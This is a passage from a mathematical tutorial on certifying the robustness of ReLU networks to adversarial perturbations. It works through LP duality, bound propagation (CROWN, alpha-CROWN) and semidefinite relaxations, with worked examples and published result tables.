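$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top\hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\ \sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} \ell_{ij}\max(\nu_{ij},0).$$

The first three terms have the same form as in the linear classifier, a score at the center of the ball minus $\varepsilon$ times a dual norm. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the $\ell_1$ norm becomes an $\ell_2$ norm. The last sum adds up the intercepts of the chords and is never positive, because $\ell_{ij}$ is negative for an unstable neuron. If no neuron is unstable, the network is linear throughout the ball and $J$ is exact.

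For the running example, the pass takes three steps. The output weight is $\nu_3 = -1$. Both neurons have the output weight $-1$ in the margin, so $\hat\nu_2 = (1,1)$. Each chord has slope $\tfrac12$, which gives $\nu_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Finally,

$$\hat\nu_1 = \tfrac12(1,1) + \tfrac12(1,-1) = (1, 0).$$

The ball has its center at the origin and radius 1, so

$$J = 2.5 - 0 - 1 + (-2)\cdot\tfrac12 + (-2)\cdot\tfrac12 = -0.5.$$

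We can write the same proof as ordinary inequalities by replacing each ReLU with its chord. The second components cancel, so $m(x) \ge 0.5 - x_1 \ge -0.5$.

### The free slopes

No $\alpha$ appeared in this calculation, because both neurons needed only their chords. The slopes matter once the second neuron has a positive output weight, as in

$$m'(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

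Now $\hat\nu_2 = (1,-1)$ and $\nu_2 = (\tfrac12, -\alpha)$, so $\hat\nu_1 = (\tfrac12 - \alpha,\ \tfrac12 + \alpha)$ and

$$J(\alpha) = 1.5 - \max(1, 2\alpha).$$

Any $\alpha$ up to $\tfrac12$ gives a bound of $0.5$, which is also the true minimum, attained at $(1,1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is $-0.5$, which is too low to give a certificate.

The dual of the LP maximizes $J$ over all the slopes, each between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter skip this search and set $\alpha_{ij} = u_{ij}/(u_{ij}-\ell_{ij})$, the slope of the chord. The factor at an unstable neuron is then the same for both signs of $\hat\nu_{ij}$, so the whole backward pass becomes a linear map. In the last example this choice is $\tfrac12$, which happens to be optimal. In general it gives up some tightness, but never validity:

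$$J(\alpha) \;\le\; \text{optimum of the LP} \;\le\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x+\delta).$$

The first inequality is weak duality, and the second holds because the LP is a relaxation. If $J$ is positive, the image is certified against that rival class, however the slopes were chosen. A primal LP solver that stops early can overstate the network's robustness, as the cutting-plane method can.

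### Bounds for every layer

The construction needs lower and upper bounds, $\ell$ and $u$, for each hidden neuron. The certificate remains valid when these bounds are loose, but loose bounds enlarge the triangles and can make a stable neuron look unstable.

In the first hidden layer, the inputs to the neurons are linear functions of the image, so the dual norm gives their exact ranges. For a neuron in the second hidden layer, Wong and Kolter treat its input as the output of a shorter network and apply the dual bound. Setting $c$ to a unit vector gives the lower bound, and setting it to the negative of that vector gives the upper bound. These ranges supply the triangles used to bound the third hidden layer, and so on to the output. Because the backward pass is linear, they can bound all the neurons in a layer with one matrix calculation.

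A small random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons shows how much this matters. Over a ball of radius $0.05$, one of its outputs ranged only from $1.81$ to $1.85$, and the LP relaxation closely approximated the true set of outputs. Interval arithmetic gave a range from $-11.68$ to $13.47$, because it discards the dependencies between neurons at each layer and the errors multiply with depth. The LP bound also weakened as the radius grew, since more neurons became unstable.

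The layer-by-layer calculation takes the most computation because it requires a pass through the network for each coordinate of the input, plus one from each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter called this the worst-scaling aspect of their method and considered it completely infeasible for images as large as the photographs in the ImageNet dataset.

### Training against the bound

The usual classification losses depend only on differences between scores, and they fall when a margin rises. Replacing each margin by its lower bound therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If $J(x)$ is the vector of bounds for all the classes, with a zero for the correct class itself, then

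$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; L\big(-J(x),y\big).$$

As with a linear classifier, combining the rivals in one loss can make this bound loose even when each margin bound is exact.

The right-hand side, including the formulas for $\ell$ and $u$, consists of matrix products, absolute values, maxima and quotients, all of which automatic differentiation can handle. We can therefore train the network by minimizing the bound with stochastic gradient descent. The weights affect the bound by changing both the margin at the center of the ball and how loose the relaxation is.

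Training could minimize this bound over the weights and the slopes together, just as the planner's solver optimized her decision and the multipliers together. Her problem stayed linear, but the training problem remains nonconvex because each layer computes $W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$, a product of weights and multipliers.

Even the exact robust loss is nonconvex in the weights, as the single-neuron example of the previous section showed, so a tighter bound would not remove the difficulty. Duality guarantees a bound on the worst-case loss of whatever network training produces, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds the best network. Wong and Kolter saw some runs on MNIST get stuck, depending on the random initial weights. Starting with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and raising it to $0.1$ over the first half of training fixed all the failures they observed.

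### The results of 2018

The main experiment used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The following table gives test error rates for this task and two others, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a data set of human activities recorded by sensors. Certified error is the share of inputs that are misclassified before any perturbation or lack a certificate.

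| Data set and $\varepsilon$ | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | on the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | on the dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
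| Human activity, 0.05 | on the dual bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

At the time, these were by far the largest networks with a proven guarantee of this kind. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one Titan X graphics card and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The gap between the last two columns is small after robust training, at most 2.9 percentage points in the table. Without robust training, the same bound can be useless, as the 100% entries show. Wong and Kolter solved the MNIST network's LP exactly and found that the dual bound with fixed slopes was extremely close to the LP optimum after robust training, but much looser for random and conventionally trained networks. Robust training had left few unstable neurons, and about 90% of the neurons in the last hidden layer were always off. Such networks are easy to certify but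 may be less expressive, and on Fashion-MNIST the clean error more than doubled. Later work on certified training addresses this trade-off.

The same pass can also measure the largest radius at which an image can be certified. For correctly classified images, this radius was around $0.007$ under standard training and about $0.1$ after robust training. A user who does not know the correct label can run the test for the class that the network predicts. If the bound is positive, no image within $\varepsilon$ receives a different label, so a perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ cannot have changed the network's prediction. The test flags every attack within $\varepsilon$, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

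### Taking the dual without relaxing first

A fixed choice of slopes gives a looser bound than the LP allows. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) looked for good multipliers for networks that others had already trained. They took the dual of the original nonconvex problem rather than of its triangle relaxation. The dual still gives a valid bound because weak duality doesn't require convexity.

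Their dual has one multiplier for the linear equation at each neuron and another for its activation function. Written for the smallest margin instead of the largest violation, it is

$$d(\mu,\lambda) = \min_{z,\hat z}\; c^\top(W_{k-1}z_{k-1}+b_{k-1}) + \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\Big[\mu_i^\top(\hat z_i - W_{i-1}z_{i-1} - b_{i-1}) + \lambda_i^\top\big(z_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_i)\big)\Big],$$

where each $z$ and $\hat z$ ranges independently over its own interval and the input over its ball. The minimum splits into a separate problem for each neuron, and a program can solve each of them by comparing a few values. Every choice of $\mu$ and $\lambda$, positive or negative, gives a valid bound, and $d$ is a concave function of the multipliers. The search for the best bound is therefore a convex problem without constraints, and the user can stop it at any time.

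In the running example, set $\lambda = 1$ for both neurons and give both the same $\mu$. The bound is

$$d = \begin{cases} -1.5 + 2\mu & \text{for } 0 \le \mu \le \tfrac12,\\ 2.5 - 6\mu & \text{for } \mu \ge \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

At $\mu = 0$ the two neurons no longer share an input, and the method reproduces interval arithmetic. As $\mu$ increases, the bound rises to $-0.5$ at $\mu = \tfrac12$ and then falls.

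The Lagrangian dual bound never exceeds the LP's value, even though the original problem contains the exact ReLUs. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron's contribution is a linear function of $\hat z$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$. A linear function has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle used in the LP. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks their dual is equivalent to that of the LP.

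Their formulation has two advantages over the dual network. The search over $\mu$ and $\lambda$ is convex, whereas the dual network's search over slopes is nonconvex because slopes in successive layers multiply one another. The formulation also works for other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, and for any set of inputs over which linear functions are easy to maximize. One such set contains the images an adversary can produce by changing at most a fixed number of pixels.

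The method requires an iterative search over two multipliers per neuron. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and rival class. For networks with smooth activations, their bounds on the error rate nearly matched the error rates that attacks achieved when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. They also obtained what they believed were the first nontrivial certified error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, though the network was not a good classifier.

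### Lagrangian decomposition

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of multipliers. It starts from the LP with its triangles and makes two copies of each hidden neuron's input. The previous layer determines copy $A$, and the triangle constrains copy $B$. For each neuron, a single multiplier $\rho$ replaces the constraint that the copies be equal with the term $\rho(\hat z_B - \hat z_A)$ in the objective. Any value of $\rho$ again gives a valid bound. For a ReLU, solving the inner problem only requires comparing the objective at the triangle's three corners.

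Decomposition has the same best bound as the earlier dual. At any multipliers $\rho = \mu$, its bound is at least as good, because it keeps a neuron's input and output together. In the running example, the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues gives a bound of $-4.5$ at $\mu = \tfrac12$ with the poor choice $\lambda = 0$. Decomposition has no $\lambda$ to choose and gives $-0.5$ at $\rho = \tfrac12$.

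Bunel and colleagues propose two ways to improve $\rho$. The first moves it in proportion to the difference between the copies. The second, a proximal method, adds a penalty on the squared difference, so a formula gives the best step size. Both use operations like those in a network's forward and backward passes, so a graphics card can solve several hundred problems at once. Each step takes longer than in the earlier dual. In the time the proximal method takes for 100 steps, the first method completes about 160 and the method of Dvijotham and colleagues about 260.

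On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, both new solvers gave tighter bounds in the same time. Bunel and colleagues then used the bounds inside an exact verifier, which splits unstable neurons into their two cases. Verifying a property took an average of 1,589 seconds with the commercial LP solver Gurobi on one processor core. On a graphics card, it took 427 seconds with the earlier dual and 369 with the proximal method. Most of the improvement thus came from replacing the general-purpose solver with a dual method that runs in parallel.

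### Bound propagation with fixed and tuned slopes

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) also arrived at the dual network, but without mentioning a dual. Their method, CROWN, bounds each activation function above and below by a straight line. It starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the ball, and the dual norm gives its minimum there. For ReLUs, the coefficients are the multipliers $\nu$ with their signs reversed.

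For the lower line $z \ge \alpha\hat z$, CROWN takes $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |\ell|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, used the slope of the chord, as Wong and Kolter did. On 100 test images per network, CROWN certified radii that were on average 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, but took about twice as long. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, a certificate took about 17 seconds on one processor core. The running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, because the method computes separate bounds for every layer.

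Minimizing the area of a neuron's relaxation does not always give the best bound at the output. In the example with margin $m'$, the second neuron has $u = |\ell| = 2$, so CROWN chooses $\alpha = 1$ and obtains a bound of $-0.5$. Using the chord's slope instead would have certified the network.

Tuning the slopes avoids this. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from CROWN's slopes and improve them by gradient ascent on the final bound, resetting any slope that leaves the interval from 0 to 1. They found this method, now known as $\alpha$-CROWN, 10 to 100 times faster than solving an LP. In the example, the derivative of $1.5 - 2\alpha$ is negative, so the search lowers $\alpha$ until it reaches $\tfrac12$ and the bound reaches $0.5$. The search is nonconvex and may miss the best slopes, but by weak duality the bound is valid wherever the search stops.

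With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the LP's value. But $\alpha$-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that LP, because it computes the pre-activation bounds by the same procedure and can tune the slopes used there too. Suppose the expression $m'$ is the input of a neuron in a second hidden layer. CROWN's slopes place it between $-0.5$ and $5.5$, so the neuron looks unstable. An LP built on these bounds gives an upper bound of about $4.58$ on the neuron's output. Slopes of $\tfrac12$ shrink the input range to between $0.5$ and $4.5$, so the neuron is always on and needs no triangle. The bound on its output then drops to the true maximum of $4.5$. An LP solver cannot make this improvement, because the problem is no longer linear once $\ell$ and $u$ are variables.

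### What current verifiers compute

Verification tools have largely adopted this approach. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that modern verifiers bound each activation function between two lines, substitute these bounds backward through the network, and tune the slopes by gradient methods, rather than relying on standard LP solvers. Under mild conditions, once the lines are fixed, the substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver with much less computation.

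The best-known of these tools is $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. Its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds, on the grounds that jointly tuned slopes can do better. It did use an exact integer-programming solver on as many hidden neurons as time allowed. When the first bound is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of these at once on a graphics card.

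Kern, Antal and colleagues extend slope tuning to activation functions that lack hand-made formulas, such as those in recent language models. For an upper line with slope $s$, the smallest valid intercept is the maximum of $f(t) - st$ over the neuron's range. This maximum is the conjugate from the theorem on nonlinear robust constraints. Every slope gives a valid line when paired with its own intercept, so a gradient method can search over slopes freely. In their experiments, this approach verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

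None of this improves the bound in the original running example, because the pre-activation bounds of $-2$ and $2$ are already exact and the bound has no free slope to tune. The value $-0.5$ is the optimum of the LP, so a proof that this network is robust must use information that the separate triangle relaxations leave out.

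## What does a semidefinite relaxation capture that a linear one misses?

The triangle relaxation cannot certify the running example because each triangle constrains only one neuron. A semidefinite relaxation also constrains products of variables, so the value of one neuron limits the values the other can take.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced two semidefinite relaxations in 2018. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* bounds the gradient of a network with one hidden layer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, from later that year, rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic equation, which works at any depth. Either relaxation certifies the running example.

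### A bound on the gradient

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the largest drop in the margin over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A network's gradient changes from point to point, but the change in the margin along a line segment is the integral of its slope, so the drop is still at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient in the ball.

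With one hidden layer, the margin is $m(x) = v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b_1) + b_2$ and its gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Raghunathan and colleagues let each $s_i$ vary freely between 0 and 1. They also wrote the $\ell_1$ norm as the largest dot product with a vector $t$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$. For $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, this gives

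$$m(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x+\delta) \;\le\; \varepsilon\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon\max_{s\in[0,1]^n,\; t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s.$$

The last problem is a nonconvex quadratic program because it multiplies $s$ by $t$. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The earlier problem of splitting three items into two groups is MAXCUT on a triangle.

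To relax it, we substitute $s = (1+\sigma)/2$, so that every variable lies between $-1$ and $1$. We then replace the constant 1 and each entry of $t$ and $\sigma$ by a vector of length at most 1, and each product by a dot product. The dot products of a list of vectors form a positive semidefinite matrix, and every positive semidefinite matrix arises this way, so the result is an SDP.

In the running example, the quadratic program is to maximize

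$$\tfrac12\big[t_1(2+\sigma_1+\sigma_2) + t_2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)\big].$$

If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are both $\pm1$, either their sum or their difference is zero, and the maximum is 2. The margin at the center is $2.5$, so this proves the exact bound $m \ge 0.5$. The SDP also allows unit vectors at right angles, whose sum and difference both have length $\sqrt2$, and its maximum is $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.414$. This proves only that $m \ge 0.086$, but that is enough for a certificate.

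### The dual needs only an eigenvalue

Solving an SDP at every training step would be too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues used its dual. Let $y$ be the vector that lists 1, $t$ and $\sigma$, let $D = d+n+1$ be its length, and write the objective as $\tfrac14 y^\top My$ for a symmetric matrix $M$. The SDP replaces $yy^\top$ with a matrix $P \succeq 0$ whose diagonal entries are at most 1. For any vector $c$,

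$$\sum_{j,k} M_{jk}P_{jk} \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0),$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. To see this, split $M$ into $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(c)$. The first part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times the trace of $P$, which is at most $D$, and the second contributes at most the sum of the positive entries of $c$. The best $c$ gives equality.

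In the running example, $c = 0$ bounds the drop by $3.06$, which is too large for a certificate. The choice $c = (2,\,2+\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2)$ makes the largest eigenvalue zero and recovers $1+\sqrt2$.

The bound on the drop depends on the weights but not on the image, so one SDP for each pair of classes covers the whole test set. The bound therefore works like the norm penalty in a support vector machine. Raghunathan and colleagues added the bound to the training loss and adjusted $c$ and the weights together by gradient descent. Each step needs only the leading eigenvectors of a few matrices, and every value of $c$ reached during training gives a valid certificate.

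They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST. It misclassified 4.2% of the clean test images. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the PGD attack raised its error to about 15%, and its certified error was 35%. This defense and Wong and Kolter's were the first trainable defenses with a guarantee for networks of this size. Wong and Kolter's convolutional network soon achieved a much lower certified error at the same radius.

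### Where the gradient bound loses tightness

Taking the largest gradient in the ball treats the margin as if it fell at its steepest rate all the way. The network from the first section has margin $m = \tfrac35 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac34) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac34)$, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each neuron is active only when its input exceeds $\tfrac34$, so the margin falls by at most $0.5$ from its value at the center. But the gradient norm is 2 when both neurons are active, so with a radius of $\tfrac12$ the bound on the drop is 1. This guarantees only $m \ge -0.4$, although the true minimum is $0.1$. Moving the thresholds closer to 1 makes the true drop arbitrarily small without changing the bound.

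Letting the entries of $s$ vary freely adds activation patterns that no input produces. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, which has slope 1. The bound allows both neurons to be on at once, so it gives a slope of 2.

Unlike these two, the step from the quadratic program to the SDP has a guaranteed limit on its loss. Grothendieck's inequality concerns sums $\sum_{ij}A_{ij}x_iy_j$ in which each $x_i$ and $y_j$ is $\pm1$. If we replace these signs with unit vectors and the products with dot products, the maximum grows by at most a constant factor $K_G$, whatever the size of $A$. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) showed that the inequality applies here. The quadratic program also contains a constant 1, but we can replace it with another sign because reversing all the signs leaves the objective unchanged.

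*New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) places $K_G$ between about $1.714$ and $1.782$. The SDP therefore certifies at least 56% of the radius that an exact solution of the quadratic program would certify. In the running example, the SDP value is only $2.414/2 \approx 1.21$ times the exact value.

If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor unless P equals NP. Wang and colleagues note that Raghavendra and Steurer proved this implication for Grothendieck's problem. The result carries over to the gradient bound because a network can contain both $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w^\top x)$ for each weight vector $w$, which makes its quadratic program exactly Grothendieck's problem. However, $K_G$ does not measure the loss from the gradient or from impossible activation patterns.

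### The ReLU as a quadratic equation

The second relaxation avoids gradients. Write $z$ for a neuron's input and $h$ for its output. Then $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h-z) = 0.$$

The equation makes $h$ equal to either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. An input between $l$ and $u$ satisfies $(x-l)(x-u) \le 0$, which is also quadratic. All the constraints are linear in the variables and their products, so Raghunathan and colleagues collected these products in a matrix $P = (1,x,h)(1,x,h)^\top$. They dropped the requirement that $P$ have rank one but kept $P \succeq 0$. The same lifting gave an exact answer for a quadratic function over one ellipsoid, but here there are many quadratic constraints.

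The SDP again replaces each variable with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector $e$, and the value of a variable is its vector's component along $e$. The equation $h(h-z) = 0$ makes the vector $h$ perpendicular to $h - z$, so $h$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $z$. The largest component that $h$ can have along $e$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(e^\top z + \|z\|\big).$$

For a real number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12(z+|z|)$. The relaxation thus replaces $|z|$ with the length of a vector, which is larger than $|z|$ when the vector is not parallel to the axis $e$.

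In the running example, $z_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1-x_2$, and the vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length at most 1. Therefore

$$\|z_1\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2 = 2\|x_1\|^2 + 2\|x_2\|^2 \le 4.$$

Either $z_1$ or $z_2$ can have length 2, but not both, because their lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The chord in the triangle relaxation, $\tfrac12(z_i+2)$, is the same formula with both lengths fixed at their maximum of 2. The total output is therefore at most $1+2$ in the LP and $1+\sqrt2$ in the SDP. At $x = (1,0)$, each neuron can output up to about $1.21$ in the SDP and $1.5$ in the LP, while its output in the real network is 1.

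The dual gives a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out. With $\mu = 1/\sqrt2$, $\lambda_1 \approx 0.854$ and $\lambda_2 \approx 0.354$ (exactly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ and $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$),

$$\begin{aligned}1+\sqrt2 - h_1 - h_2 ={}& \lambda_1(1-x_1^2) + \lambda_2(1-x_2^2) - \mu\sum_{i} h_i(h_i-z_i)\\ &+ \mu\sum_{i}\big(h_i - \tfrac12 z_i - \mu\big)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-1)^2.\end{aligned}$$

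For the real network, the terms $h_i(h_i-z_i)$ are zero and everything else on the right is nonnegative, so $h_1+h_2 \le 1+\sqrt2$ and the margin is at least $2.5 - (1+\sqrt2) \approx 0.086$. The proof does not use the inequalities $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, and adding them would not tighten the bound, because the SDP's optimal solution already satisfies them.

The following table compares the lower bounds on the margin for this network and the one with thresholds at $\tfrac34$.

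| Network | True minimum | Triangle LP | Gradient SDP | Quadratic-ReLU SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Thresholds at $\tfrac34$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the SDP. For example, if the input is known to lie between $-1$ and $3$, then at an input of 0 the triangle allows outputs up to $0.75$, while the SDP allows outputs up to $\sqrt3/2 \approx 0.87$. The triangle's upper edge is a linear constraint, so adding it to the SDP gives a bound at least as good as either relaxation alone.

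The advantage of treating neurons jointly grows with their number. Raghunathan and colleagues considered $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and random weights of $\pm1$, and bounded the sum of the outputs. When every input is 0, the triangles let each neuron output $d/2$, so the LP bound is at least $nd/2$. In the SDP, the equations $h_i^2 = h_iz_i$ limit the length of the whole output vector to $\sqrt d$ times the largest singular value of $W$. With high probability, the sum is therefore at most a constant times $n\sqrt d + d\sqrt n$. When $n = d$, the LP bound grows like $d^2$, while the SDP bound grows only like $d^{1.5}$.

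### Networks trained for something else

In a deeper network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and a single matrix holds the products from all the layers. The relaxation needs a quadratic range constraint for every hidden neuron as well as for the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the ranges with interval arithmetic. When they left these constraints out, the certified error exceeded 90%.

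They tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks that either other researchers had trained or they had trained themselves with other methods. The table gives error rates on 1,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Network trained on | PGD attack | Quadratic-ReLU SDP | Triangle LP | Gradient SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gradient SDP (one hidden layer) | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| the LP dual (one hidden layer) | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
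| PGD attacks (three hidden layers) | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The LP and the gradient SDP work well only on networks trained for them. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons can switch on or off in the network trained on the LP dual, compared with 75% in the network trained on the gradient SDP, so the LP's triangle relaxation does badly on the second network. The gradient SDP bounds the slope over the whole input space, so its bound is loose for a network whose slope is small only near real images. The quadratic-ReLU SDP gave the lowest certified error on all three networks, even those trained for the other bounds.

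The 100% for the LP overstates its weakness, because the LP used the same interval ranges as the SDP to keep the comparison equal. The layer-by-layer dual bounds of Wong and Kolter would have made its triangles smaller. The 18% for the SDP was still a new kind of result, since it was a useful certificate for a network trained only against attacks. Many of the uncertified images may be truly vulnerable, since their average margin after a PGD attack was $1.2$, compared with $4.5$ for certified images. Each SDP took about 25 minutes to solve, even though the networks were small.

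### When is the semidefinite bound exact?

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) found conditions under which the semidefinite relaxation is exact for a modified attack. The attacker chooses a target vector $\hat h$ and looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input $\hat x$ that brings the ReLU outputs within distance $\rho$ of $\hat h$. If the relaxation is exact, its solution also gives the smallest such change.

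For one neuron with $\hat h = 1$, the SDP has a gap only when $\hat x$ is negative and $1/(1+|\hat x|) \le \rho < 1$. For example, when $\hat x = -1$ and $\rho = 0.75$, the output must reach $0.25$, so the input has to move by $1.25$, but the SDP gives a lower bound of only about $1.15$. In the vector picture, $\hat x$ becomes the point $-e$, and the vectors $x$ that permit an acceptable output form a region bounded by a hyperboloid around the axis $e$. The SDP computes the distance from $-e$ to this region. This distance is exact when the nearest point lies on the axis, because that point corresponds to a real input, but in this example the nearest point lies off the axis.

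For a hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, let $\hat h_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target and put $\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. Zhang proved that the SDP is exact if

$$\rho < \frac{\hat h_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W\hat x - \hat h\|_\infty < \frac{\hat h_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

It is also exact if the outputs at $\hat x$ are already within $\rho$ of the target, because then no change is needed. The two displayed conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They require every entry of the target to be positive and the rows of $W$ to be linearly independent, so the number of neurons cannot exceed the number of inputs. If the rows are orthonormal, $\kappa$ is 1 and the first condition becomes $\rho < \hat h_{\min}/4$.

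The theorem does not guarantee that ordinary certificates are exact for networks with one hidden layer. An ordinary attacker only has to make the margin negative, which corresponds to a target infinitely far away and an infinite $\rho$. Zhang notes that the SDP for this problem is often loose. It is loose in the running example, which has a single hidden layer and a gap of $0.414$.

Adding a layer makes the SDP looser, even if the layer doesn't change the function the network computes. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, the relaxation of one ReLU allows an output of up to $0.5$ at $x = 0$. The relaxation of two ReLUs allows about $0.60$, even if we add the constraint that the intermediate value lies between 0 and 1. The bound is higher because the vector for the intermediate value already points away from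 the axis, and the next ReLU turns its extra length into a larger output. Zhang's experiments used a convolutional MNIST network, with the outputs for another image as the target. The SDP gave an exact solution in every case for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers.

Other exactness results restrict how neurons share inputs. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) found conditions under which a related SDP, called DeepSDP, is exact for a single neuron, for an ellipsoid of inputs, and for a box of inputs when the weight matrix is diagonal. A diagonal matrix gives each neuron its own input, so the problem splits into separate single-neuron problems.

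*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) allows some sharing but uses a stronger relaxation. The identity for the running example is a sum-of-squares certificate, which writes the difference between the bound and the objective as squares plus constant multiples of the constraints. At order 2, the multipliers may be polynomials, as long as no term exceeds degree 4. This can give tighter bounds, but the SDP becomes much larger. A block-sparse relaxation limits its size by restricting each polynomial to variables from one group of neurons.

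They prove that this order-2 relaxation is exact for one hidden layer and a box of inputs under four conditions, after removing the stable neurons:

- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other.
- The two neurons in a pair depend on their shared inputs only through one common linear combination.
- Whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron in a pair can still be switched on or off by its private inputs.
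- Any direct effect of a pair's inputs on the output, through neurons that are always on, depends only on that shared combination and on the combinations of private inputs that the two neurons use.

Their example contains the pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+\tfrac12u_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_3-\tfrac12u_1)$, with all inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The shared input $u_1$ moves each neuron's input by at most $\tfrac12$, and the private input, $u_2$ or $u_3$, moves it by up to 1. Once $u_1$ is fixed, the neurons are independent. Azuma and colleagues use this to show that the convex hull of the pair's joint graph follows from the hulls of the single neurons if each hull includes the shared combination as a variable. These hulls are polyhedra, so an LP can also solve the problem exactly under the four conditions. The triangle relaxation is weaker because it uses only the total range of each neuron's input.

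The theorem does not cover the neurons in the running example, because they share both inputs along two different directions and have no private inputs. It also does not cover any fully connected layer with two or more unstable neurons, since all neurons in such a layer read the same inputs. Azuma and colleagues leave open what happens when a pair shares more than one direction or when a neuron shares inputs with several others.

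## Can semidefinite bounds be computed for large networks?

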